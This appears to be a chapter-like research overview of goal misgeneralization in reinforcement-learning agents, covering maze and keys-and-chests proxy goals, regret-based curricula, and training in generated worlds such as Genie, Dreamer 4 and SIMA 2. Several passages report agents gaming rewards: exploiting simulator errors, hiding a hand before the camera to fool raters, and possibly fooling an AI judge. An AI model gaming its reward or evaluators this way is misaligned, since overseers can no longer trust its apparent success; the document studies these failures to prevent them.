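The maze agent whose internal target Mini and colleagues could move comes from the same family of experiments. In the basic version, the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, and the agent learned to go there. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in progressively larger regions around the corner. Performance in fully random mazes improved, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

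Varying the cheese's position somewhat in the maze did less to teach agents the intended goal than a similar change did in CoinRun. One possible reason is that an agent that goes to the corner first and then looks around loses only a few steps if the cheese is nearby. Such levels distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, but the regret from following the proxy in them is small.

Another maze experiment tested whether an agent would follow colour or shape. The agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned to seek the colour more than the shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, however, shape usually mattered more than colour. Both teams' agents learned from images, and the training rewards favoured neither feature. The result must depend on details of the objects, images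 or networks, which makes it hard to predict which proxy an agent will learn.

In the keys-and-chests game, the agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. During training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test, there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

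Training never rewarded this agent for picking up keys, which were useful only for opening chests. But keys were scarce enough that an agent could do well by treating them as valuable in themselves. The game is therefore a useful comparison for the hypothetical XLand agent that seeks to control whatever object its instructions name, since control is also a means to reward in most tasks.

### A partner that was always right

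The agent in these studies most closely related to XLand follows its partner from sphere to sphere, even when the partner leads it into penalties. DeepMind's Cultural General Intelligence Team described its training environment in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022). The team wanted an agent that could learn from others, and did not design the environment to produce a proxy goal.

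That environment, GoalCycle3D, borrows XLand's division of a task into a world, a game and co-players. A program generates square arenas between 16 and 37 metres across, with varying amounts of bumpy ground and varying numbers of obstacles to jump over, duck under or walk around. The game is to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, drawn at random. The agent gains 1 point for entering the next sphere in the order and loses 1 for entering a wrong one. The order is a cycle that the agent can follow in either direction, so with five spheres, a random guess is right one time in 12.

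The partner is a scripted bot that knows the order. The training program varied the bot's speed and how often it disappeared from view. But Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues note in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023) that the agent met only near-perfect experts in training. The partner's route was therefore as reliable a guide to reward as the right-hand wall in CoinRun. An extra training target also pushed the network to track the partner's position.

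The agent copies the bot faithfully. Bhoopchand and colleagues ran 1,000 trials in which the bot demonstrated one of the two rewarding directions, and the agent followed that direction in every cycle it completed. If the bot demonstrated a wrong route and then vanished, the agent kept repeating it.

More varied worlds did not make the agent more independent. To measure how much it relied on the expert, Bhoopchand and colleagues took the agent's average score with the expert's help, subtracted its score alone and divided the result by the expert's own score. If the agent scores $F$ with the expert there throughout, $S$ by itself and $H$ when the expert leaves halfway, and the expert scores $E$, this cultural transmission score is

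$$CT = \frac{(F + H)/2 - S}{E}.$$ Suppose the expert scores 20. An agent that can only follow scores 20, 0 and 10, which gives a CT of 0.75. An agent that also remembers the route scores 20, 0 and 20, for a CT of 1. If the agent can work out the order by itself, it scores 20 every time and its CT is 0.

When every training world was a flat arena 16 metres across with four spheres, the agent learned first to follow, then to remember, and finally to find the order by trying spheres and noticing which were wrong. In a second run, the program gradually enlarged the arena to 37 metres. CT stayed above 0.7, and the agent never reached the stage of experimenting alone.

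The designers wanted this reliance, and their program widened the range of worlds only while CT was high. The result therefore shows that variety in one part of a task can make a shortcut in another part more valuable, but not that it always does. In a large arena, wrong guesses lead to a lot of walking, so following someone who knows the way saves more walking than it does in a small one.

It is less clear that the agent has the wrong goal. An agent that wanted to visit the spheres in the right order, but had learned that partners are never wrong, would also follow a misleading partner. The penalties should make it doubt its partner, but they would have little effect if its prior gave no weight to misleading partners. Bhoopchand and colleagues also found a single unit in the agent's memory that becomes active whenever the agent is inside a sphere, regardless of whether it is following an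 expert or has just seen a positive reward. The unit therefore seems to register arrival at any sphere, right or wrong, but a single unit is little evidence of what the whole network is tracking.

The remedy that Bhoopchand and colleagues propose applies on either reading. They would train the agent with a mixture of partners, including unreliable ones and ones with different objectives, so that it learns whom to copy. XLand's agents already had partners with many different goals, and they had little reason to learn to copy indiscriminately. But GoalCycle3D varied its terrain, obstacles and games by the same general method as XLand, and that variety did not make up for training only with reliable partners.

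### Average return and worst-case regret

Designers can vary the coin's position once they suspect that it matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues look for a training method that works when nobody has identified the proxy goal. They prove in their first theorem that an agent trained to maximise average return can keep a proxy goal if levels that distinguish it from the intended goal are rare enough. They therefore propose training the agent to minimise its maximum regret instead.

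Suppose, for example, that the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of maze levels. One agent always goes to the corner, so its regret is 1 in those levels and 0 in the rest. Another agent looks for the cheese but navigates a little clumsily, so its regret is 0.05 in every level. The first agent has the better average return, because its average regret is only 0.01. But its maximum regret is 1, compared with 0.05 for the second, so the new objective favours the second agent, which has the intended goal.

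The second theorem turns this into a guarantee. Suppose training finds a policy whose maximum regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible. If the policy can see the whole level, the lowest possible maximum is 0, because some policy does the best thing in every level. For any mixture of levels $\Lambda$ that the agent might meet after training, its shortfall is then

$$\max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda) - V^R(\pi;\Lambda) = G^R(\pi;\Lambda) \leq \max_{\Lambda'} G^R(\pi;\Lambda') \leq \varepsilon.$$

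The first inequality holds because no mixture can have higher regret than the worst one. The proof doesn't use the proxy goal, so the guarantee covers every proxy, including those nobody has thought of. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that an agent within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on every mixture of levels must be one of these low-regret agents, whatever its training method.

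The guarantee covers only levels that training can choose from. It also assumes that training finds the levels with the highest regret, though if the levels it finds have slightly lower regret, the bound weakens only in proportion to the shortfall.

Training on the levels where the agent's return is lowest fails because those levels are the impossible ones, where regret is zero. In the experiments with cheese in the corner, walls cut off the cheese in about 80% of the training levels this method stored, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels from the generator. The resulting agents did badly even in ordinary mazes.

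### How regret brings rare levels forward

In practice, one program trains the agent while another, called the adversary, searches for levels where the agent's regret is high. Suppose one level in 1,000 is distinguishing. A corner-seeking agent has a regret of 0.9 in those levels and 0.02 in the others, where it makes small navigation mistakes. If training samples levels at random, distinguishing levels account for only about 4% of the agent's total regret, so training mostly pushes the agent to correct its navigation mistakes.

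Now suppose the adversary evaluates 10,000 levels and keeps the 100 with the highest regret as training levels. It will find about ten distinguishing levels and keep them all, so they make up about 10% of the training levels, a hundred times their natural share. If the regret in each of the other 90 is still about 0.02, the ten distinguishing levels account for about 83% of the agent's total regret. An agent that learns to go for the cheese now improves much more than one that only gets better at navigating.

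The adversary chooses levels based on the agent's regret, so it needs no information about cheese or corners. Once the agent has learned to look for the cheese, its regret in the distinguishing levels falls and the adversary stops favouring them. This works as long as the adversary can measure regret and the generator produces some distinguishing levels to begin with.

### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the method in three small environments modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. In each, a mouse moves through a generated 13-by-13 maze that it can see in full. For each environment, the team wrote one generator for ordinary levels and another for distinguishing levels, then mixed the levels. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and included 0% and 100% for comparison.

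| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels needed with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

With smaller shares of distinguishing levels and random sampling, the agents did well in ordinary levels and badly in distinguishing ones. In the distinguishing levels, the mouse still competently reached the corner or the dish, or went on collecting keys, so these were cases of goal misgeneralization.

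Making 2% of levels distinguishing ones helped a lot in CoinRun, but it would not have been enough in two of these environments. The share that random sampling needs is therefore specific to each experiment, and it would be a mistake to apply these figures to XLand. The way an agent sees a level can also change the share needed. In the dish environment, the researchers gave the network the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, which made the dish easier to learn about. When they gave each position once, all the training methods were fairly robust to the proxy even with few distinguishing levels.

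Longer training with random sampling was a poor substitute for more distinguishing levels. With one distinguishing level in 1,000, agents in the dish environment gradually overcame the proxy as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. When distinguishing levels were rarer still, agents trained for 1.5 billion steps performed worse than agents trained for 200 million steps with most regret-based methods.

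One regret-based method was a version of prioritised level replay, the method behind AdA's main curriculum. The other, ACCEL, also makes small changes to the levels it has kept, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the altered versions in which the agent's regret is high. In the main experiments, these changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but they could produce many variants of a distinguishing level that ACCEL had already found.

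Each method used one of two measures of regret. The exact measure was the best possible return, calculated from the shortest routes, minus the agent's current average return. The practical measure replaced the best possible return with the highest return the agent had ever achieved in that level.

In the cheese-in-the-corner environment, all the regret-based methods produced cheese-seeking agents when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. The strongest combination, ACCEL with the exact measure, was robust in all three environments at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to one in 100,000. Prioritised level replay with the practical measure was generally the least robust of the regret-based combinations, but it still usually beat random sampling.

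### Where the method failed

The guarantee holds whatever the share of distinguishing levels, but in practice every method except ACCEL with the exact measure stopped working below some share. A method that only replays levels cannot use a level it never encounters. Some agents also reached the cheese almost everywhere in a test maze but missed it in particular squares.

The worst failure came in the keys-and-chests environment, where ACCEL with the practical measure did worse than random sampling because the measure directed it to the wrong levels. Most ordinary levels had three keys and ten chests, while distinguishing levels had ten keys and three chests. With so few chests in the distinguishing levels, an agent that focused on collecting keys seldom had a lucky run that showed how much reward was available. If the agent earns 0.1 in a level where 0.9 is possible, and has never earned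 more, the practical measure gives a regret of 0 instead of 0.8. ACCEL then made the error worse by generating variants of the levels it selected.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that current estimates of regret fail to identify challenging levels, and that this problem gets worse as environments grow. Their new estimate outperforms the existing ones, and works best when combined with a new way of generating levels. They aimed to improve agents' general performance in new environments, so a natural next step would be to repeat the keys-and-chests experiment with their estimate and see whether it also corrects the proxy goal.

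If the generator produces no distinguishing levels, replay can't help, but editing might. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran a version of ACCEL whose edits included moving the cheese to a random square or swapping whether keys or chests were scarce. It filled its stock with distinguishing levels and prevented goal misgeneralization, even though the original generator produced no such levels. Designers using this method don't have to spot the proxy goal, but the edits they permit must be able to produce a level that exposes it. A version that could only move walls, for example, would never have taken the cheese out of the corner.

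### Preferences left over from earlier training

In the experiments with regret, the mixture of levels is fixed and the agent is evaluated at the end. Brown and Young's maze experiments suggest that the order of training also matters. When an agent's first and second targets shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and the second target's new feature gained much less value than it otherwise would have.

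Suppose an agent first learns to reach red rings and then trains on red crosses. Going for anything red already works in the second stage, so there is little pressure to learn about crosses. Reversing the order can leave the agent with substantially different preferences. By analogy, a proxy goal that forms early could be hard to replace if it still earns reward, and levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal might help more before the proxy forms. Brown and Young did not test this with levels that penalised the earlier preference.

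They also tried to predict such preferences. Their model simulates how training changes a few variables that represent how much the agent values each feature. From the training history alone, it predicted with good accuracy which objects agents would choose, including after kinds of training that the researchers had not used to fit it. If this worked in richer environments, designers could learn which proxy to worry about before generating any levels. So far, the model covers two stages of training and a small set of colours and shapes.

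### What carries over to XLand and AdA

These experiments suggest that some proxy goals are less likely than others in XLand. If a proxy conflicts with a kind of goal that the generator often produces, a sizeable share of the tasks distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal, and even random sampling tends to correct the agent. This applies to a fixed preference for one object, and probably also to a desire to control whatever object the goal names. The proxies and habits most likely to survive are those that fail only in situations the generator rarely or never produces.

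AdA's curriculum is another reason for optimism, because it prioritized tasks on which AdA's estimated regret was high. If AdA had pursued a proxy goal that reduced its reward on some tasks, the curriculum could have given it extra practice on those tasks. The grid-world results show that this can work with a method from the same family.

The grid-world experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't show that a regret-based curriculum worked for AdA. AdA's curriculum could replay tasks but not edit them, like the weaker of the two kinds of method in those experiments. It also measured regret by the errors in AdA's own predictions, which was not one of the two measures they tested. AdA's measure misses an agent that pursues a proxy goal and correctly predicts that it will earn nothing. If that agent had once earned 90 on the task by luck, the practical measure from the grid worlds would give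 a regret of 90.

A curriculum could also miss situations like the one in Spacer Tool, the pushing task that AdA failed, because XLand's generator hardly ever produces them. A curriculum that only replays tasks would have few such situations to select, even if it measured regret perfectly. A proxy goal that reduces reward only in such rare situations could go undetected for the same reason.

The guarantee is also weaker for AdA, which can't see the whole task. When the rules are hidden, even the best agent will sometimes try the wrong combination first, so some regret is unavoidable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theorem to such cases by adding this unavoidable regret to the bound. If every agent has a regret of at least 0.4 on the hardest tasks, an agent can also have a regret of 0.4 on easier tasks, where a perfect score is possible, and still count as optimal under the objective.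 Such an agent could be pursuing a proxy goal on the easier tasks. AdA's program reduced this problem by measuring regret only on the last trial.

Researchers could directly test whether AdA's kind of curriculum picks out levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, for an agent that is supposed to follow instructions. They could rerun the three grid-world experiments with AdA's measure of regret and add a description of the goal that changes from level to level, which would take fairly few resources. The test would not show whether XLand's generator produces enough of these levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training in learned models of environments, including Genie, for agents that need a wider range of situations than a hand-written generator can supply.

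## Worlds generated by learned models

XLand's designers wrote rules for everything in it, so its agents never trained in a situation those rules couldn't produce. Generative world models instead learn from video what usually happens next, and from a written prompt they can produce a candy store or a forest that nobody designed. They could supply variety that a hand-written generator lacks. But no program keeps a record of where the objects in these worlds are, so another model usually has to judge whether the agent has succeeded. The worlds also reproduce regularities from the videos.

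### From video to a playable world

A generative world model predicts the next video frame from recent frames and the player's actions. Let $x_t$ be the frame at timestep $t$, $a_t$ the action, $c$ the prompt and $k$ the number of past frames the model can use. It draws each new frame from a probability distribution,

$$x_{t+1} \sim p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{t-k+1}, \ldots, x_t,\ a_{t-k+1}, \ldots, a_t,\ c).$$

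The new frame becomes part of the history, the player acts again, and the process repeats many times a second. A mug that goes out of view reappears only if the model predicts a mug there.

*Game Worlds on Tap* explains that Genie 2 acts as both the graphics engine and the physics engine of a game. A system from the company World Labs instead turns an image into a three-dimensional mesh and leaves the physics and the rules of the game to other software.

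Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe how they built a model that simulates Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building things. The model first compresses each frame into a list of numbers, $z_1$. In training, the program mixes this list with random noise $z_0$,

$$z_\tau = (1 - \tau)\, z_0 + \tau z_1,$$

where $\tau$ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean frame. The network learns to recover $z_1$ from the mixture, the earlier frames and the actions. To generate a new frame, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up in four passes. It produces 21 frames per second on a single graphics processor and can look back over 9.6 seconds of play.

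The model needs surprisingly few recordings of what players pressed. Hafner and colleagues trained it on 2,541 hours of video but supplied the actions for only 100 of them. Its predictions scored 85% on one measure of image accuracy and 100% on another, where 0% is the score of a model trained without any actions and 100% is the score of one trained with all of them. Ordinary web video, which comes without a record of actions, could therefore supply most of the training material for such simulators, and with it most of the regularities they learn.

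### From Genie 1 to Genie 4

The first Genie, published in 2024, generated two-dimensional game worlds. Genie 2, released that December, generated three-dimensional ones, and Google DeepMind (2024) hoped it would let researchers train agents in "a limitless curriculum of novel worlds". Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state* reports that Genie 2 could in theory run for up to 60 seconds but often began to hallucinate much earlier.

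The worlds generated by Genie 3 (2025) stay consistent for several minutes. According to the NeurIPS keynote abstract *Genie 3*, the model runs at 24 frames per second and lets users change a world with text while they are in it. Google's *Project Genie* introduced a prototype that let adult US subscribers to the company's AI Ultra plan create and explore worlds with the model.

*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the next version on 27 October 2026. It adds sound, more advanced physics and more natural human movement. At first only trusted testers could use it, but Google opened it to some of its paying subscribers on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*).

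Genie 4 relies on Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models. According to Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, Gemini Omni bases the simulation on how real things look and behave, while other Gemini models interpret the user's prompts, plan events and help keep the world coherent. Details and objects can still drift, especially in long sessions, after several complicated edits, or as the user moves around. A session lasts "a few minutes".

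That is long enough for one of XLand's two-minute episodes but too short for AdA's longest ones, which took more than half an hour. AdA also relied on the rules of its world staying the same between trials. A learned model can start each trial from the same frame, but it may not predict the same result each time.

On its Genie 4 page, Google DeepMind names training agents as a future use of the model and describes only one experiment, which comes from robotics. A Gemini model writes a detailed plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it renders the scene. The page gives no success rates.

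### Learning Minecraft without playing it

Hafner and colleagues went further and trained an agent, Dreamer 4, entirely inside their simulation of Minecraft. They started with recordings of people playing, labelled with events such as obtaining an item. From these, the network learned to predict frames, then the players' actions and the rewards for 20 tasks. In the last stage, the agent practised by reinforcement learning in the simulation, starting from recorded moments and using the network's predicted rewards instead of real ones. A penalty kept the agent's behaviour fairly close to what it had learned from human players.

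The researchers then tested the agent in the actual game for 1,000 hour-long episodes. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. Practice in the simulation made the agent faster than imitation alone did and raised its success rates, particularly for the hardest items, so skills learned inside a generated world can work outside it.

The result is less informative about goals. The agent receives its task as one of 20 labels, which it can't combine into new goals the way XLand's agents could combine predicates. To reach diamonds, it follows a fixed series of these labels, including one for each tool it needs, so it doesn't have to work out the order itself. An agent with 20 separate habits, each triggered by its own label, could produce the same scores.

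### SIMA 2 in unfamiliar games

SIMA 2 (SIMA Team, 2025) is Google DeepMind's agent for following instructions in three-dimensional games. Like a human player, it receives the screen image and acts through a keyboard and mouse. The team built it from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and fast Gemini model, and trained it mostly on recordings of people playing. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose outcome a program could check. Training covered three research environments and seven commercial games, including Valheim, No Man's Sky and Goat Simulator 3.

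In these games, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players. The SIMA Team also tested it on Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA, both of which were kept out of training. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 succeeded at least once in 26 of 50 kinds of task, and SIMA 1 in only two. The tests were also hard for people who had never played these games, who succeeded on roughly 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample from ASKA. The SIMA Team warns against comparing people and agents too closely, because people more often failed by running out of time and agents by exploring badly.

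SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of a third unfamiliar game, The Gunk, with a person giving it instructions one by one. In worlds generated by Genie 3, it could find its way to particular places in cities and natural landscapes, although it had trained only in games and research environments. The SIMA Team presents these two tests as demonstrations, without success rates.

SIMA 2 often stops when it has finished a task. In XLand, an agent that stopped once its cubes were in the right arrangement gave some evidence of recognising success, because nothing in its training had shown it when to stop. But SIMA 2's training data included examples of staying still after completing a task, and an agent that keeps acting fails some of the tests. SIMA 2 may still stop because it recognises success, or it may be imitating those examples.

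SIMA 2 also writes down its reasoning, which XLand's agents could not do. When told to go to "the house colored like a ripe tomato", it reasoned that this meant the red house and went there. Such text may not reveal the agent's goals, because in the training examples for this reasoning, a Gemini model wrote the reasoning to fit actions that a player had already taken. SIMA 2 may therefore have learned to describe its actions plausibly as well as to choose them by reasoning. A tester could check whether the reasoning guides its actions by replacing "red house" with "blue house" in the text and seeing which house it walks to.

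### What Gemini already knew

Varied training tasks can't fully explain SIMA 2's success in new games, because much of what it needed was already in Gemini. SIMA 2 follows instructions in French, German, Chinese and emojis, although all its gameplay training was in English, so its understanding of the other languages came from Gemini. The SIMA Team chose Minecraft partly to see how far the agent could use what Gemini had already learned about the game, which features in a huge amount of online material. ASKA is a better test of the gameplay training because it came out only in 2024, so Gemini had probably learned less about it.

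Gemini's knowledge was not enough either. Without training on gameplay, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of the tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%. Both parts of SIMA 2's training therefore mattered, but these figures don't show how much the variety of games contributed. Researchers could measure that by training two copies of the same Gemini model on the same amount of gameplay, one on a single game and the other on all ten.

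Hafner and colleagues trained two agents to imitate the same Minecraft recordings. One started from scratch, and the other from Gemma 3, a pretrained model for images and text. The pretrained agent did significantly better, and made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. Its advantage can't have come from more varied tasks, since both agents learned from the same ones.

Pretraining could also affect which goal an agent learns. An agent trained from scratch has to learn from rewards that "mug" means the mug and not whatever usually stands next to it. A model pretrained on millions of captioned pictures can already tell the two apart fairly well, which makes some proxy goals less likely. One reader of *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained* wanted XLand to have instructions in ordinary language and a pretrained language model to read them, and SIMA 2 has both. But an agent that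 understands an instruction may still not follow it if it learned a conflicting habit in training.

### Tasks and rewards from Gemini

The SIMA Team also let SIMA 2 improve without further human demonstrations. One Gemini model looks at the game and sets a task that seems achievable. SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, based on whether SIMA 2 completed the task and how directly it did so. SIMA 2 then trains on its own scored attempts, and the cycle repeats. The researchers adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos. They count a score of 50 or more as success.

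The ASKA experiments first used a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 initially succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players.

However, the same kind of Gemini judge that supplied the rewards also measured the improvement. If training had taught SIMA 2 to score well with the judge without completing the tasks, these scores would also have risen. Another test gives better evidence that SIMA 2 improved. After it had practised tasks that Gemini set, a person instructed it to work through ASKA's sequence of tools and buildings. Within an hour it built a shelter, which it had not managed before this training.

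The SIMA Team then repeated the process in Genie 3. SIMA 2 trained in generated urban settings on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. Its score rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most of the test tasks, which were set in natural landscapes and included finding a red mushroom.

The change from city to countryside shows that SIMA 2 learned more than the layout of particular streets, but it does not distinguish the intended goal from many proxy goals. A lollipop in a shop and a red mushroom in a forest are both bright, conspicuous objects, so an agent that habitually approaches such objects might find both.

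### The mug beside the kettle

Suppose, for illustration, that a world model learned from videos in which 98% of kitchen mugs stand beside a kettle. If the kitchens it generates follow the same pattern and the task is "go to the mug", an agent that goes to the kettle will reach the mug 98% of the time. Only the other 2% of kitchens are distinguishing levels, where going to the kettle doesn't reach the mug.

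In a world built like XLand, a program would normally place the mug and the kettle independently, so they would rarely end up together. If designers noticed that the two often appeared together, they could change the program and check that this had stopped. XLand's goal formulas also define the reward exactly. When the mug is on the windowsill and the agent is beside the kettle, near(me, mug) is false and the agent gets no reward.

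Designers can change a generated world by writing a prompt, such as one for a mug on the windowsill and a kettle on the stove. In Genie 3 and Genie 4, they can also try to move the mug while the agent is playing. This is easier than programming a new kind of kitchen, but designers have to think of each change, and the model has to produce what the prompt describes. Mugs may also tend to appear at counter height or near the centre of the picture, and few designers would think to write a prompt that varies this.

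Real videos also contain exceptions that nobody has to invent, such as mugs left in the bath or on top of the washing machine. A generator that reproduces these exceptions will produce levels that distinguish the intended goal from proxies no designer has considered. XLand's generator could do this only within the limits of its rules. So learned worlds are not necessarily worse at correcting proxy goals. How well they do depends on how common such exceptions are in the videos and whether the model reproduces them.

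Smoothing would be a particular problem in this test. Suppose the agent sees the mug on the windowsill, turns away and walks to the kettle. By the time it arrives, the model may no longer be able to use the part of the history that showed the windowsill. The model then has to fill in the worktop beside the kettle, and it would add a mug because one usually stands there. The agent would find a mug by going to the wrong place, so a tester who set up this kitchen to expose the proxy goal would end up rewarding it.

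### Errors in the simulation

Simulators already make mistakes of this type. Hafner and colleagues asked a person to try 16 tasks inside several learned models of Minecraft. The player completed 14 in the researchers' own model and five in the large version of Oasis, another simulator. Oasis failed at building tasks because, after the player had placed a few blocks, it added large structures that the player had not built, which the researchers call "autocompletion".

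An agent training in Oasis to build a wall could learn to place two or three blocks and wait for the rest to appear, which would leave the wall unfinished in the actual game. Hafner and colleagues found that earlier models also changed the item a player was holding. Even in their own model, items in the player's inventory sometimes changed over time. For a goal like "hold the purple sphere", such an error could give or take away reward regardless of what the agent did.

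Agents have exploited errors in learned simulators. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of a game in which monsters throw fireballs. The agent learned to move in ways that kept the simulated monsters from firing, or made the fireballs disappear as they formed. In the most predictable version of the simulation, it survived about ten times as long as it did in the actual game. When the researchers made the simulation more random, the trick worked less well, and the agent became much better at the actual game.

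That agent may have aimed to survive all along but learned something false about fireballs. XLand's agents and their pit raise the same difficulty. But a trick that earns reward in every simulated episode can also become a habit, and nothing in training would discourage it.

A simulator that has information about the agent's goal can also make success too easy. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*, Genie 3 receives only the agent's actions, not its goal. Hafner and colleagues likewise designed their network so that the agent's task can influence the simulated future only through its actions. They also trained the frame predictions only on a general sample of play, leaving out an extra set of clips chosen because the player had completed a task. Including those clips could have taught the model that attempts generally succeed,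 leading it to produce what they call "optimistic generations".

The robotics demonstration with Genie 4 lacks this separation, because the simulator receives captions that describe the steps of the plan. If a caption describes the robot picking up a pipette, Genie 4 might show that happening even when the arm's movements would have missed. That may be harmless for illustrating a plan, but an agent trained this way could earn reward for movements that don't work.

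A world model's short memory causes a less obvious problem. Hafner and colleagues' model is consistent over only about 9.6 seconds, so an agent gains little by remembering where it saw something half a minute ago. Genie 3 and 4 stay consistent for much longer, but an agent trained in a world where objects drift would still learn to rely on its memory less than it should in a real kitchen. It might then search the usual places for a mug, such as the worktop beside the kettle, even after seeing it somewhere else.

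### Errors in the judge

A judge that sees only video can also mistake apparent success for real success. In 2017, OpenAI trained a simulated robot to grasp an object, using people's comparisons of short clips of its behaviour. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI fixed this by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge. A model that watches a single video feed has the same difficulty with depth as those people did.

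The SIMA Team had to correct a simpler kind of success check. Commercial games don't expose their internal state, so the team uses programs that read text on the screen to detect whether SIMA succeeded. In the earlier tests, a message that appeared for a moment could count as success. For some tasks, the researchers now require the text to stay on screen for several seconds, so an agent can't pass by opening the right menu by accident and moving on. Along with other changes, this made the tests harder, and SIMA 1 scored lower on them than before.

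When no program can check the result, the SIMA Team has five people rate each video, because people don't always agree about whether the agent succeeded. An AI judge that agrees well with people on average could still make the same mistake every time a particular situation comes up. Random mistakes mostly slow training down, but an agent can learn to exploit a consistent one.

The SIMA Team's scoring instructions also reward directness. In a kitchen, an agent that walks straight to the kettle looks more purposeful than one that checks the windowsill first. If the judge can't clearly see whether a mug is behind the kettle, the agent that went straight there might score higher.

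The two kinds of error can add up. In the 2% of kitchens where the mug is on the windowsill, if the simulator draws another mug beside the kettle 40% of the time, and the judge wrongly passes the agent at the kettle in 30% of the remaining cases, the kettle-seeking agent succeeds in 40% + 18% = 58% of these kitchens. It should succeed in none. Averaged over all kitchens, its shortfall compared with an agent that always finds the mug drops from 2% to 0.84%, so the training signal for correcting it is less than half as strong.

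If the mug on the windowsill also disappears from the simulation half the time before the agent gets there, the mug-seeking agent succeeds in only 50% of these kitchens, and the agent with the proxy goal now gets more reward. More training, or more kitchens from the same generator, would strengthen the wrong behaviour.

Choosing tasks by regret would not help, because an estimate of regret that relies on the judge's scores misses the same mistakes as the judge. SIMA 2's task setter has this problem too, since it uses the judge's scores to find skills that need more practice. If an agent that seeks kettles scored well on finding mugs, the task setter would count finding mugs as a skill the agent already has.

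SIMA 2, its task setter and its judge are all Gemini models, so they may share biases about where mugs are usually found or what a finished task looks like. If researchers use Genie 4 for training, Gemini will influence the simulation as well. A judge from an unrelated family of models, or a person who checks a sample of the videos, would be more likely to catch a mistake that the Gemini models share.

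### Worlds written as code

Language models can also write worlds as computer programs. OMNI-EPIC, which Maxence Faldor, Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses them to propose tasks that are interestingly different from earlier ones and to write the code for each world and its reward. An ordinary physics engine then runs the world. The SIMA Team cites this work for the idea of a universal reward function, which can score an agent on any possible task.

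In such a kitchen, the mug has an exact position. It can't vanish when the agent looks away, and the program can calculate whether the agent is near it. The model that writes the code may still put the mug next to the kettle, since mugs usually go there, but a designer can find that line of code and make the position random.

The reward can also fail because the rule is wrong, even if the simulator is accurate and the judge is consistent. Suppose the task is "put the mug on the table", but the code checks only whether the mug is at the height of the table. An agent could earn reward by holding the mug at that height anywhere in the room. However, anyone who can read code could find this mistake before training begins.

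Code-written worlds therefore keep much of XLand's precision while allowing more kinds of task. But they can include only what the physics engine can simulate, so they are a poor substitute for Genie in tasks that involve, say, crowds or flowing water. Genie also has limits as a training environment. Hafner and colleagues note that Genie 3 accepts only camera movements and one general "interact" button, so it can't give an agent the detailed control that Minecraft requires.

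### How to look for a proxy goal

SIMA 2's scores in Genie 3 measure how well it finds things, but researchers would need a different experiment to show what it is looking for. They could generate kitchens in which the mug and the kettle are far apart but both visible from the start, so that the agent needs no memory. A person would check each recording to confirm that neither object had moved or been duplicated. Researchers would tell the agent to "go to the mug" in half the attempts and "go to the kettle" in the other half, and the person would record where it stopped.

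The most useful comparison would be of SIMA 2 before and after practising finding mugs in ordinary generated kitchens. If, when asked for the mug, the earlier copy went to the mug and the later copy went to the kettle, the practice would have taught the agent a proxy goal or a habit that pretraining had not. If both went to the mug, the researchers could repeat the practice with fewer exceptions in the kitchens and a less accurate judge, to find out how much of each kind of error it takes to change the agent's behaviour.
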